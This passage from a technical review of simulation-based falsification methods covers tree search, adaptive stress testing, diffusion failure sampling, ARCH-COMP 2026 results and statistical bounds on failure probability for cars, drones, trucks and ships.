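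1. Starting at the root of the tree, choose regions for successive segments until it reaches a place where it can add a new region.
2. Add that region to the tree.
3. Run an optimiser such as CMA-ES for a few seconds, with the early segments confined to the chosen regions and the later ones free.
4. Record the lowest robustness found, and update every earlier choice on the path if this is better than its previous record.

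At each branch where it has already tried all the regions, the program picks the region $a$ with the highest score

$$\left(1 - \frac{R(a)}{R_{\max}}\right) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{N(a)}}$$

where $R(a)$ is the lowest robustness found through that region, $R_{\max}$ is the highest such record in the tree, $N$ is the number of visits to the branch and $N(a)$ is the number that went on to $a$. Suppose $R_{\max}$ is 10. One region has a record of 2 after ten visits and another has a record of 4 after two visits. With $c = 0.2$ the scores are 0.94 and 0.92, so the program returns to the better region. With $c = 0.5$ they are 1.15 and 1.39, and it tries the less explored one.

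The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded and the average time of the successful runs in seconds. Both versions of CMA-ES could run for up to about 900 seconds.

| Behaviour that breaks the requirement | Random | CMA-ES alone | CMA-ES with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car holds a speed between 53 and 57 for 20 seconds | 1 (301) | 10 (194) | 10 (697) |
| Car reaches 100, then slows to 65 by the end | 0 | 4 (209) | 7 (787) |
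| Engine exceeds 4,770 rpm, then drops below 600 within a second | 0 | 3 (76) | 9 (384) |
| Fuel mixture stays off target for 4 seconds | 10 (243) | 3 (256) | 7 (337) |

Tree search helped most when the car had to do one thing and then its opposite. In those tasks one half of the requirement can mask the other, but the tree makes the optimiser try different combinations of early and late inputs. Tree search was slower on problems that CMA-ES could already solve, and random sampling beat both on the fuel-mixture problem. Zhang and colleagues also chose each optimiser's settings using results on these same benchmarks, so the benefit may be smaller on a new system.

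This version needs only the outputs of complete runs from the simulator. With more regions per segment, trying every region at each branch takes too many simulations. Zhang and colleagues also tested progressive widening, which limits a branch with $N$ visits to about $0.7N^{0.85}$ regions, or 35 after 100 visits.

**Las Vegas tree search** makes the time resolution part of the tree. Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues designed it on the assumptions that a trajectory should be only as detailed as necessary and that extreme values are more likely to cause failures. Each new piece of a trajectory can be long or short. Long pieces use the most extreme values, and short ones use values in between.

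The program starts by favouring long pieces. In Corso and colleagues' scheme, each finer level has half the weight of the one above, so the program chooses among three untouched levels with probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%. A level's weight falls as the program rules out its pieces. If it has ruled out half of the long ones, the probabilities become 40%, 40% and 20%. After choosing a level, the program either tries a new piece or returns to an old one, with some preference for old pieces that led to low costs.

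To rule out a piece early, the program calculates the lowest and highest robustness that the complete run could still have. If a car must stay below 120 for 20 seconds and has already reached 125, the run is a counterexample whatever happens next. If the 20 seconds have passed without a violation, no later input can cause one, so the program abandons that branch. This saves time only when the requirement can be decided before the run ends. Ramezani also warns that tree methods may miss failures that depend on rapid changes, because reaching them would take a long series of short pieces.

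### Learning how to disturb the system

Reinforcement learning replaces the list of disturbances with a policy, a rule that takes the current state and returns the next disturbance. "Steer towards the other car when it starts to turn" is a policy, and it stays the same length whether the run has 20 steps or 2,000. The program adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to increase the total reward over many runs. The simulator only has to restart and move forward one step at a time, so it doesn't need to load saved states. It can also have its own randomness. But Corso and colleagues note that training can take many simulations and can be fragile.

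Adaptive stress testing, which looks for likely failures, often uses reinforcement learning. Its reward has three cases:

$$r(s,x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the miss distance and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Among failing runs, the most likely one has the highest total.

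The total reward can be higher for a run that narrowly avoids a collision than for one that ends in a collision. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives another driver a 97.6% chance of doing nothing unusual at each step, a 1% chance of slowing moderately and a 0.1% chance of slowing sharply. With these probabilities, a 20-step run in which one sharp slowdown causes a collision scores about $-7.4$. A collision that takes two moderate slowdowns scores $-9.6$, because it is about ten times less likely. An undisturbed run that misses by three metres scores $-3.5$, which is better than both. Testers therefore multiply the miss distance by a large number or add a fixed penalty for runs without a failure.

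Lee and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing to find the most likely ways for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to allow a mid-air collision. They could not observe the simulator's state, so they used Monte Carlo tree search with random seeds as the branches. Each seed fixes all the random draws for one time step, and the list of seeds so far replaces the state. The simulator had to report only the probability of each step, whether the run had ended, whether a failure had occurred and the miss distance. Koren and Kochenderfer later used a neural network with a memory, which receives the initial conditions and the disturbance it produced at the previous step. Unlike the tree, the trained network can start from new initial conditions without a new search.

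A reward that arrives only at the end makes learning harder, because it is unclear which of hundreds of disturbances earned it. Müller and colleagues had this problem when training a ship's controller to obey traffic rules. The full requirement was that the controller always handle encounters with other ships correctly, which could be checked only after the whole voyage. They removed the outer "always" and judged each encounter separately, shortly after it happened. A tester can do the same when training a policy to cause violations, if the requirement can be split into separate events.

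### When access to the state helps

A search can reuse work if it can save and reload the simulator's state. Suppose it tries ten endings for a 20-step run, varying only the last five steps. Ten complete simulations take 200 steps. Saving the state after step 15 and reloading it for each ending takes 15 steps plus 50 for the endings, or 65 in total. The longer the shared part, the more steps this avoids. If the simulator has to replay the first 15 steps every time, it avoids none, although the intermediate states can still guide the search.

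The state can also show progress that the final score doesn't reflect. If a failure requires the car to reach high speed and then brake, a run that reaches high speed but never brakes may score no better than one that stays slow. A random tree still stores the high-speed state and can continue from it later.

These advantages are small when the trajectory is short. A whole-trajectory optimiser has to choose only ten numbers in AT1 and three in the F-16 benchmark. It is also the safer choice when the simulator hides its state or contains randomness that the tester can't repeat. A very large state is a problem too, because distances between states are not very informative when most of the variables are irrelevant to the failure. Reinforcement learning makes sense when the run is long, simulations are fast, and the tester wants to reuse the policy in many situations.

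### Looking for more than one failure

A search that stops at the first counterexample may miss other failure modes. Engineers can repair the first problem and search again, but a repair may take weeks, and they need to know early whether there is one flaw or several. Continuing the same search often doesn't help, because an optimiser mostly returns variations on the first counterexample and a learned policy tends to repeat whatever earned a high reward, a problem testers call mode collapse.

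One remedy is to reward the search for failures that differ from those it has already found. A more ambitious aim is to sample failures in proportion to how likely they are, so that every common failure mode appears. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer do this by calculating $v(s)$, the probability that a run will eventually fail from state $s$. They start from the failures and work backwards. They then choose each disturbance with probability

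$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)}$$

where $s'$ is the state that $x$ leads to. Suppose a driver can only slow down, with probability 1%, or continue normally. If the chance of an eventual collision is 20% after slowing and 0.1% otherwise, the method picks the slowdown about 67% of the time. They prove that if $v$ is exact, this rule produces failures with the correct relative probabilities.

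The calculation has to cover every state. In their driving simulation, each car has 900 states, so two cars have 810,000 combinations and five cars have about $6 \times 10^{14}$. They therefore solved the problem for the test car paired with each of the other cars and trained a neural network to combine the answers. In tests with two and five cars at a junction, the method found more failures than random sampling and the cross-entropy method. The pairwise solutions leave out accidents in which two other cars affect each other, so the network has to learn about those from full simulations.

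### Truck failures from a diffusion model

Diffusion-based failure sampling aims at the same distribution without calculating probabilities for every state. Like DiffTilt, it uses a diffusion model, but it trains the model on increasingly dangerous disturbance trajectories:

1. Draw trajectories from the probability model $p(x)$ and simulate them.
2. Keep the least safe of them, for example the worst 30%.
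3. Train the diffusion model on these and generate new trajectories.
4. Simulate the new ones and repeat from step 2.

If the model perfectly reproduced the trajectories selected in each round, eight rounds would concentrate it on the worst 1 in 15,000 trajectories. Unlike a single Gaussian in the cross-entropy method, the model can represent several separate groups of failures as it shifts towards more dangerous trajectories.

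*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) compares this method with adaptive stress testing on the software of a commercial self-driving truck. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, supported the study, and some of its employees took part. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. At every time step, the search adds an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The assumed errors are Gaussian and grow with distance. Their standard deviation along the road is 2 metres when the vehicle is 50 metres away in that direction.

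Random errors from this model made a standard academic driving model collide in 40% of runs, but the commercial software did not collide in any of 2,000 runs. Warner and colleagues then trained each of the two search methods with 1,000 simulations and evaluated it on 300 more.

| | Random errors | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
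| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the failures | none found | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | none found | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing was far better at producing collisions, but they mostly followed one pattern and required errors that were much less likely. The diffusion method found only nine collisions in its evaluation. Warner and colleagues describe these as more varied, and about as likely as ordinary random error sequences. The diffusion method had only two rounds of 500 training simulations, which may partly explain its low collision rate. Four of its nine collisions were unavoidable by the time the danger was apparent, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it can. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

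The results of adaptive stress testing depended heavily on its settings. With a learning rate of 0.0003, 96% of training runs ended in a collision, but with 0.001 or 0.00005, 3% did. A smaller penalty for safe runs produced fewer collisions, but those collisions were more probable.

Warner and colleagues also looked for common patterns in 300 failures from adaptive stress testing. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few basic shapes whose weighted sums reproduce the data as closely as possible. Grouping the results gave three typical error sequences, which they call "eigenfailures", and replaying these caused a collision in every scenario they tried. An engineer can learn more from these three sequences than from 300 separate runs. However, all three come from the method that suffered mode collapse, so they may be versions of one flaw. They also include an unnecessary step,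 because the policy first pushed the perceived position to the right when a collision required an error to the left.

The probabilities depend on the error model, which represents the largest errors the sensors are allowed to make rather than measured errors. The model also draws a new error at each step, so it may understate the likelihood of failures caused by persistent errors.

### Ships that choose waypoints

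*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, November 2026) used adaptive stress testing on a ship's collision-avoidance system. One learned policy controls two other ships, which act as adversaries. Earlier work had set an adversary's acceleration at short fixed intervals, which could produce jerky, unrealistic courses. In this study, the policy instead chooses up to five waypoints for each ship, setting an angle and a distance for each waypoint. It chooses a new waypoint only when the ship comes within 300 metres of the previous one. The policy therefore sets at most 20 numbers over a whole encounter, and each has a lasting effect on a ship's course.

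The simulator combines components from different suppliers and hides some of their internal states, so the main version of the policy has a memory of earlier observations. Instead of the usual reward, the method uses one that discourages sharp changes of course and encourages courses that would intercept the test ship, but contains no measured probabilities of how real ships behave. The collisions therefore look plausible but are not necessarily the most likely ones.

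After training on 100 traffic situations, the policy with a memory caused a collision in 68 of them. Two policies without a memory, trained by different algorithms, caused collisions in 58 and 54. The gap between 68 and 58 could be due to chance, and the reward rose almost identically during training for those two policies. Each policy trained on ten million decisions, or at least a million simulated voyages, whereas the falsification competition allows 1,500 simulations per run. That much training is worthwhile only if testers can reuse the policy. Sitorus and colleagues report that it also worked on new encounters and on another version of the collision-avoidance system.

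The system under test can respond to only one ship at a time, by reducing throttle and turning right, and this weakness was known from the start. An earlier version of the method, with a single adversary, had found near misses but no collisions. Many of the 68 collisions may therefore be the same failure in different traffic. Checking which ship the system was avoiding when it hit the other one would show how many are.

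## Choosing an optimiser: what the comparisons show

Comparisons in which several teams work on the same problems are better evidence than papers that introduce a falsification method, because those papers nearly always show the new method beating others on some problems. The longest-running of these comparisons is the yearly ARCH-COMP competition. Khandait and colleagues published its 2026 results in July.

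### The 2026 competition

Eight tools took part, alongside uniform random sampling, which does no optimisation. Each tool had ten runs per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per run. The teams chose the form of the input signal in the first format, and the organisers prescribed it in the second. The teams behind the two new tools, CRLFal and GLLMPro, targeted only the second format. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning and rewards each step according to how much it contributes to a violation. GLLMPro prompts the language model GPT-5 for up to eight inputs at a time.

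Each team ran its tool on its own machines and submitted the failing inputs, and a separate program checked that the inputs stayed within their limits and broke the requirement. The organisers introduced this check in 2021. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) report in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* that it immediately uncovered configuration errors and discrepancies between computations. The checker can also reject a correct result. It rejected some fuel-control failures because the throttle was just below the limit of 61.2 degrees and the required file format had rounded it up to the limit.

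The table shows five requirements in the first format. AT2 limits engine speed for 10 seconds, AT1 limits the car's speed for 20 seconds, and AT54 sets a minimum time for each stay in fourth gear. CC4 requires that, within any 30 seconds, a five-second stretch begins in which the gap between the last two of five cars stays at 8 or more. SC requires the pressure in a steam condenser to stay within a narrow band. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those runs in brackets. A dash means the tool has no result.

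| Tool | AT2 | AT1 | AT54 | CC4 | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 10 (7.6) | 0 | 3 (932) | 0 | 0 |
| ARIsTEO | 10 (17.2) | 0 | 10 (740) | 0 | 0 |
| ATheNA | 10 (179) | 0 | 0 | 2 (618) | – |
| CRLFal | 10 (20.7) | 10 (30.7) | 10 (23.3) | 8 (43.6) | – |
| FalCAuN | 10 (128) | 10 (448) | – | 10 (474), unconfirmed | 0 |
| FlexiFal | 10 (64) | – | 10 (102.5) | – | – |
| ForeSee | 7 (52.4) | 8 (473) | 10 (40.4) | 8 (523) | 0 |
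| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (9.7) | 0 | 6 (1,008) | 0 | 0 |

Khandait and colleagues conclude that no tool has a definitive advantage over all the others, and they advise engineers to choose according to their own needs.

### Why random sampling won on AT2

Uniform sampling needed fewer simulations on AT2 than any tool in the table because the failing region is large. Part-X's estimate that 9% to 18% of the search space fails implies that random sampling needs 6 to 11 simulations on average to find a failure, and uniform sampling took 7.6. An optimiser can hardly improve on that, because it needs about as many simulations to learn anything about the cost function.

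Ψ-TaLiRo's average of 9.7 is effectively another result for random sampling. Its optimiser, ConBO-LS, draws 100 points from the search space before it starts modelling, so any average well below 100 reflects the starting sample. The same is true of Part-X, which the organisers list separately, because it begins with 20 samples and averaged 6.7 simulations on AT2.

The prediction is less accurate in the second format, where Part-X estimates that 12% to 28% of inputs fail. That implies an average of 4 to 9 simulations, but uniform sampling took 18.8. Ten runs would rarely average that many by chance, so either the estimate is too high or the two methods did not sample in quite the same way.

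### Copied results and the wrong baseline

The organisers copied CRLFal's and FlexiFal's first-format entries from the second format, which the rules allow because a team may choose step-shaped inputs in the first format as well. ForeSee's entries for the transmission and the five cars are also identical in both formats. But uniform sampling has separate results for the two formats, and they differ greatly on the gear requirements.

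| Requirement | Uniform, first format | Uniform, second format | CRLFal | FlexiFal | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT51 | 1 (923) | 10 (20.5) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (77.5) | 10 (34.0) |
| AT54 | 3 (932) | 10 (47.9) | 10 (23.3) | 10 (102.5) | 10 (40.4) |

On AT51, all three tools are slower than random sampling of step inputs, which is the fair comparison, although they seem far better than random sampling when the comparison uses the first format. On AT54, CRLFal is still clearly faster than random sampling of step inputs, ForeSee is about as fast, and FlexiFal takes twice as long. The form of the input matters more here than any optimiser. Uniform sampling found three AT54 failures in about 13,300 simulations in the first format, and one in every 48 simulations in the second.

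### The hard cases

ATheNA's hand-made objective for AT1 favours high throttle and low braking, which steers the search towards the corner of the box where AT1 fails, yet ATheNA found no violation in any of its ten runs in either format. Its simulated annealing search probably came close to the corner but not close enough, since even full throttle exceeds the limit by only 0.21. FalCAuN can hit the corner exactly because it allows only three throttle values and two brake values. GLLMPro violated AT1 in the first simulation of every run in the second format.

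Part-X and ConBO-LS come from the same toolbox, but their results on AT1 in the first format were opposite. Part-X succeeded in all ten runs, after 35 simulations on average, while ConBO-LS never succeeded. ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all ten transmission requirements.

On CC4, FalCAuN reported failures in all its runs, but the checker did not confirm them. FalCAuN samples the cars' state only every five seconds, so it can miss what happens in between. CRLFal's eight successes are more impressive because its team stopped each run after 100 simulations.

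No tool broke SC in 2026, although it does have failures. In the *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), FReaK broke it in all ten runs of the first format, after 45 simulations on average, and also broke AT1 and CC4 every time. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so the best entry in the 2026 tables is not always the best known result. SC can also be broken without a surrogate like FReaK's. In 2021, the Breach toolbox broke it in 48 of 50 runs using a pulse generator, searching over only the period and delay of the pulses instead of the 20 separate input values in the prescribed format.

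GLLMPro's other results against uniform sampling are uneven. On a pacemaker requirement, it needed 4.8 simulations on average, while uniform sampling succeeded in only six of ten runs, after an average of 576 simulations. On AT54, GLLMPro needed 161 simulations and uniform sampling needed 48. On CC5, GLLMPro succeeded in seven runs, while uniform sampling succeeded in all ten and was much faster.

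### How much a difference in the tables means

Several teams ran the same tool with the same stated settings in 2025 and 2026, so we can roughly judge how repeatable the figures are. ForeSee's average on AT2 fell from 136 simulations to 52, and its average on AT51 rose from 15 to 34. A twofold gap between two tools is therefore weak evidence that one is better. ARIsTEO broke AT6c, a requirement on speed and engine speed, in all ten runs in 2025 and in none in 2026. That difference is too large to be chance, so something other than the listed settings must have changed.

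Ten runs are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A tool that succeeds in eight of ten could have a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

The averages cover successful runs only, which flatters tools that often fail. ATheNA's 618 simulations on CC4 come from two runs, and the other eight used up 1,500 each. Dividing all the simulations by the number of successes is fairer, because it estimates what an engineer would spend by restarting after every failed run:

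$$\text{simulations per success} = \frac{\text{simulations in all ten runs}}{\text{number of successful runs}}$$

On CC4 this gives about 6,600 for ATheNA, 900 for ForeSee and 69 for CRLFal. At least one published average seems to follow a different rule. In the second format, Ψ-TaLiRo succeeded once on CC4, with a mean of 1,387.3 simulations and a median of 1,500. The two would be equal if only the successful run counted. The figures fit if the team counted nine failed runs at 1,500 simulations each and the successful run took 373.

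The simulation counts leave out human effort, such as the reverse-engineering behind ATheNA's cost functions. They also leave out the trials FlexiFal's team ran to find the smallest starting data set that still led to a failure. Many results are missing from the comparisons too. For example, CRLFal has the strongest record on the transmission and the five cars but no results on any other model.

The models are also small. Each has at most three inputs, none includes a camera or other perception system, and the simulated time is at most 100 seconds. The organisers don't compare running times, because the teams used different computers. Researchers who present a new method often take the figures for competing methods from these tables. Kötz and colleagues, for example, copied the 2024 results without rerunning the other tools, so their comparison has all of the same problems.

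### Four solvers and three objectives in 2020

An older experiment controlled the conditions better. Lidén Eddeland, Miremadi and Åkesson (2020), in *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification*, ran four optimisers on 19 of the competition's requirements, using the same input form for all of them. They chose optimisers with ready-made MATLAB versions that need little setting up. They also compared three objectives: standard robustness, the additive version, and a constant score that shows only pass or fail. They ran each combination 50 times, with at most 300 simulations per run.

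The table gives the percentage of successful runs with standard robustness, and the average number of simulations in those runs. AFC27 concerns how quickly an engine's fuel mixture settles after a sudden throttle change.

| Requirement | Annealing | SNOBFIT | CMA-ES | Nelder-Mead | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 52% (163) | 100% (36) | 100% (46) | 86% (187) | 0% |
| AFC27 | 50% (138) | 100% (35) | 100% (4) | 72% (110) | 40% (115) |
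| F16 | 10% (168) | 40% (136) | 32% (147) | 12% (143) | 2% (267) |
| AT51 | 90% (79) | 100% (10) | 36% (11) | 100% (17) | 100% (20) |
| CC5 | 10% (148) | 10% (152) | 8% (30) | 32% (126) | 36% (149) |

SNOBFIT had the highest success rate, or tied for it, on 17 of the 19 requirements when using its best objective for each. No optimiser or objective was always best. Standard and additive robustness gave similar results on most requirements, and the pass-or-fail score was worst overall for all four optimisers.

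Results on 14 of the 19 requirements don't show whether optimisation helps, because uniform sampling succeeded in at least 92% of runs on 12 of them and no method succeeded on the other two, CC1 and SC. Of the remaining five, optimisation clearly helped on AT1, AFC27 and F16. No method did well on CC4. On CC5, only SNOBFIT with the pass-or-fail score beat uniform sampling, with a 54% success rate. That score contains no information about direction before the first failure, so the improvement must have come from the way SNOBFIT spreads out its samples.

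The AT51 row shows the effect of a plateau. CMA-ES had the same 36% success rate with standard robustness as with the pass-or-fail score, so the robustness value gave it no more information than the verdict. The additive objective raised the rate to 64%, still well below that of random sampling.

The CC1 results suggest that the form of the input can affect whether a search finds a violation. None of the 650 runs found one in 2020, but in 2026 uniform sampling found one in every run, after 10 to 16 simulations on average. The 2020 experiment used only four control points per input for a 100-second simulation, whereas the competition's second format has 20 segments. The coarser inputs in 2020 probably explain the difference, although the model may have changed since then.

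### A procedure for choosing

These results suggest starting with a short pilot and choosing an optimiser only if the pilot finds no failure. Breach did something similar in the competition, as Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) describe in *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report*. It tested up to 64 corners of the box, then quasi-random points (which spread more evenly than random ones) until it had run 100 simulations in total, and then ran Nelder-Mead from the best points so far. They note that a requirement that consistently fails within the first 100 simulations is probably easy to falsify.

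The pilot should include a hundred uniform samples, which have a 95% chance of hitting a failing region that fills 3% of the box. It should also include some corners. Two forms of input, such as smooth curves and steps, are worth trying because the choice made such a difference on AT54.

Many identical scores in the pilot suggest plateaus, where an optimiser has little to guide it. The engineer should then change the objective function before changing the optimiser, for instance by scoring the continuous signal that triggers a warning light instead of the light itself. Recording which part of the requirement determined each score also helps, because a part that determines every score may be masking the others.

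Running one input five times shows whether the simulator adds its own randomness. If it does, the lowest score in the pilot is partly luck. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the luckiest of 200 otherwise equal runs will score about 1.4 below the true value, and a search that starts there will start from an input that is no better than the rest. Fixing the random seed solves this. If that is impossible, the program should repeat the most promising runs before relying on their scores.

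**Choose by cost, dimension, access and knowledge.** The boundaries below are rough, and a problem may fit more than one row.

| Situation | First choice |
|---|---|
| Simulations take seconds, and there are up to about 20 inputs | CMA-ES with restarts, or line search |
| Simulations take minutes or hours, and there are up to about 20 inputs | Bayesian optimisation |
| Simulations take minutes or hours, and there are more inputs | A model of the system, then TuRBO |
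| Many requirements apply to the same system | A model of the system |
| The simulator can save and reload its state, and runs are long | Tree search |
| The equations or reliable derivatives are available | Local descent from many starting points |
| Engineers know roughly what a failure looks like | Their guesses as starting points, or a restricted input form |

Müller and colleagues report that path-planning methods, which include random trees, tend to perform well in high-dimensional state spaces. Random trees still need a meaningful measure of distance between states.

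If the choice remains unclear, the engineer can divide the simulations equally between two very different methods. This takes at most about twice as many simulations as using the better method alone, and it protects against a bad choice. In the second format in 2026, ForeSee never broke CC2, which uniform sampling broke after 12 simulations on average. On AT1, ForeSee succeeded eight times and uniform sampling never did. Alternating between them would very probably have broken both CC2 and AT1.

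### A drone: one second and ten dimensions

Suppose a delivery drone must stay within 2 metres of its planned path. The tester controls the side wind and the headwind, with five control points each, so a disturbance trajectory is a list of ten numbers. Each simulation takes one second, and the team has one computer for a ten-hour night, or 36,000 seconds.

The pilot can be large, because five repeats of one input, 200 uniform samples and all 1,024 corners take only about 20 minutes. Suppose the repeats agree, so there is no noise, and the scores are all different, so there is no obvious plateau. If the smallest margin is 0.6 metres, the pilot has also found no failure.

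CMA-ES suits this case because it takes almost no time to choose the next input. With 10 samples per generation and 50 generations, the first run uses 500 simulations. If the population doubles at every restart, six runs use

$$500 \times (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32) = 31{,}500$$

simulations, or 8 hours and 45 minutes. The night is long enough for the pilot and all six runs, the last of which has a population of 320.

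A method that takes five seconds to choose each input would allow only 6,000 simulations in the same night, and a standard Gaussian process would slow down long before reaching that number. A language model that takes 82 seconds per step, as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues measured for GPT-5-mini, would allow about 430. But running ten of its suggestions before the main search would take only 14 minutes and could find a failure as simple as AT1's.

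If 190 of the 200 uniform samples had scored exactly 0.5, CMA-ES would be a poor choice. The team should look for a better cost function and, until it has one, run random samples overnight with several forms of input.

### A lorry: one hour and forty dimensions

Now suppose the system is a self-driving lorry in a detailed simulator, and each simulation takes an hour. The tester controls four disturbances with ten control points each, so the search has 40 variables. Four computers are free for ten days, which allows 960 simulations.

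There are about $10^{12}$ corners, too many to simulate. But if each disturbance stays constant for the whole run, there are only four numbers to choose and 16 corners. The first day can cover those 16 corners, 40 random runs with constant or slowly changing disturbances, and 40 random runs with all 40 numbers free to vary. That uses 96 simulations and leaves 864.

Most of the methods that suit the drone now need too many simulations. A finite-difference gradient takes 41 simulations, so local descent could take only 21 steps. With 40 inputs, CMA-ES normally uses 15 samples per generation, so it could run for 57 generations. It would have to learn 820 separate entries in its covariance matrix, with few or no simulations left for restarts.

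A surrogate model of the system is a better first attempt than a model of the cost, because each hour-long run yields thousands of measurements of the lorry's behaviour but only one cost value. In 2025, FReaK found violations of every transmission and five-car requirement in the first format, using fewer than 180 simulations on average. The transmission and five-car models are far simpler than a lorry with cameras, so the team should test the surrogate before trusting it, by fitting it to 70 of the pilot runs and checking how well it predicts the robustness of the other 26. If the predictions are poor and don't improve after another 40 or so simulations, the team should try another method.

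TuRBO is the natural optimiser to try next. In tests by Ramezani and colleagues, it found failures in two hard 40-input problems after 242 and 717 simulations on average. Both averages are within the number of simulations left here. TuRBO can also start from all the earlier runs. With Thompson sampling, four random draws from its model give four different inputs, one for each computer. Even five minutes per choice would add only about 8% to an hour-long simulation.

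Changing how the simulator runs may save more time than changing the optimiser. If the simulator can stop as soon as the requirement is broken or can no longer be broken, many runs will take less than an hour. If it can save its state and the first 40 minutes of each run are uneventful driving, each new run can start from the 40-minute mark and vary only what follows. Each simulation then takes 20 minutes, which triples the number the team can run, but the search can no longer find failures that begin in the first 40 minutes.

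## When the search finds no failure

Suppose the drone team runs more than 32,000 tests overnight and finds no failure. This is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. As each CMA-ES run converges, its samples concentrate in one basin, so the last few hundred give almost no information about the rest of the box.

*Part-X* describes what to conclude from a search that finds no failure as an open question for nearly all falsification methods. These methods are fast because they concentrate simulations where earlier results looked promising, but this leaves other parts of the input space untested. Restarts help, but a misleading cost function or a set-up mistake can stop every run from finding a failure. ForeSee found no failure in ten runs on CC2, even though about one random input in twelve violates that requirement, so a configuration error is a more likely explanation than bad luck. An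 engineer who had only ForeSee's results could easily have concluded that the system was safe.

### What independent samples can show

Independent random samples are worse at finding rare failures, but they support a definite conclusion when they find none. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent runs all pass is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

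$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

For 1,500 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is just under 0.2%. If the true probability were higher, fewer than 5% of 1,500-run tests would have no failures.

Only 200 of the drone team's simulations were independent uniform samples, so its bound is about 1.5%. The 31,500 CMA-ES simulations do not lower it. If the team had also used those for uniform sampling, the bound would be below 0.01%. A team that needs both a thorough search and a bound has to reserve part of its budget for random runs.

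Corso and colleagues quote a different formula, Hoeffding's inequality. After $N$ runs without a failure, it gives

$$\Pr[P_{\text{fail}} \ge p_0] \le 2e^{-2Np_0^2}$$

The inequality is valid here but requires far more runs than necessary. It allows for any amount of variation in a quantity between 0 and 1, whereas the outcome hardly varies when failures are rare, because almost every run gives the same result. The number of runs it requires therefore grows with $1/p_0^2$ instead of $1/p_0$.

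| Bound on the failure probability, at 95% confidence | Runs needed, exact formula | Runs needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.8 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 184 million |

A Bayesian calculation starts from a belief about $p$ and updates it after each run. If every value of $p$ is equally likely at first, the calculation requires 2,994 clean runs for a bound of 0.1%, almost the same as the exact formula. It can also include earlier evidence. A team that treats tests of a previous software version as equivalent to 1,000 clean runs needs only 1,994 more, but the result depends on whether the two versions are that similar.

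### Volume is not real-world probability

These bounds apply only to the distribution that produced the samples. Sampling throttle and brake settings uniformly measures the share of the search space that leads to failure, which can differ greatly from the share of real journeys that fail.

Suppose a car fails only when the throttle is above 95 at all seven control points. That region fills $0.05^7$ of the box, or less than one part in a billion, and no realistic number of uniform samples would hit it. But drivers hold the throttle down when they join a motorway, and if 1% of journeys include such a moment, the real failure probability is 1% per journey. Conversely, a large failing region can consist of inputs that no driver would produce.

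Sampling from a realistic model $p(x)$ fixes this to the extent that the model is accurate. In the self-driving truck study, 2,000 runs with random sensor errors produced no collisions, which puts the collision probability below 0.15% under the assumed error model. Adaptive stress testing found many collisions, but these required very unlikely errors, so the two results are consistent. The 0.15% bound does not apply if real sensor errors persist from one moment to the next.

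### Measuring coverage

If there is no probability model, or failures are too rare for their probability to be estimated, a tester can measure how well the samples fill the space. Corso and colleagues describe several ways to do this.

Dispersion is the largest distance from any point in the box to its nearest sample. If the cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the dispersion is $r$, and every sample has a margin above $Lr$, this proves that no point in the box can fail. However, engineers rarely know $L$, and no such limit exists if the cost jumps.

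Star discrepancy measures how evenly the samples are spread. For a box $B$ inside the space, it compares the fraction of samples in $B$ with the fraction of the volume that $B$ fills:

$$D(B) = \frac{\text{samples in } B}{\text{all samples}} - \frac{\text{volume of } B}{\text{total volume}}$$

If 60% of the samples lie in the left half of the space, that half has a discrepancy of 0.1. The star discrepancy is the largest such difference, in either direction, over all boxes that share a particular corner with the whole space. A value near 0 means that every such box has a share of the samples close to its share of the volume.

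The growth rate is the increase in coverage per added sample. Esposito and colleagues proposed it for coverage of the system's states, where full coverage may be impossible. If the disturbances can bring a vehicle to only 5% of its conceivable states, a test set to run until it reaches 90% coverage never stops. With the growth rate, testing can stop once new samples add almost no coverage.

All three measures become much less useful when there are many inputs. In a two-dimensional unit box, 1,500 well-placed samples can reduce the dispersion to roughly 0.015. In ten dimensions, the dispersion with 1,500 samples is at least 0.43 wherever the tester places them, because 1,500 balls of smaller radius could not cover the box. Reducing it to 0.1 would take at least 3.9 billion samples.

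Star discrepancy fails in a different way, because leaving a small region untested barely changes it. The part of a ten-dimensional box where every input is in its lower half fills $1/1{,}024$ of the volume. If a test set had no points there, the gap would contribute only about 0.001 to the discrepancy.

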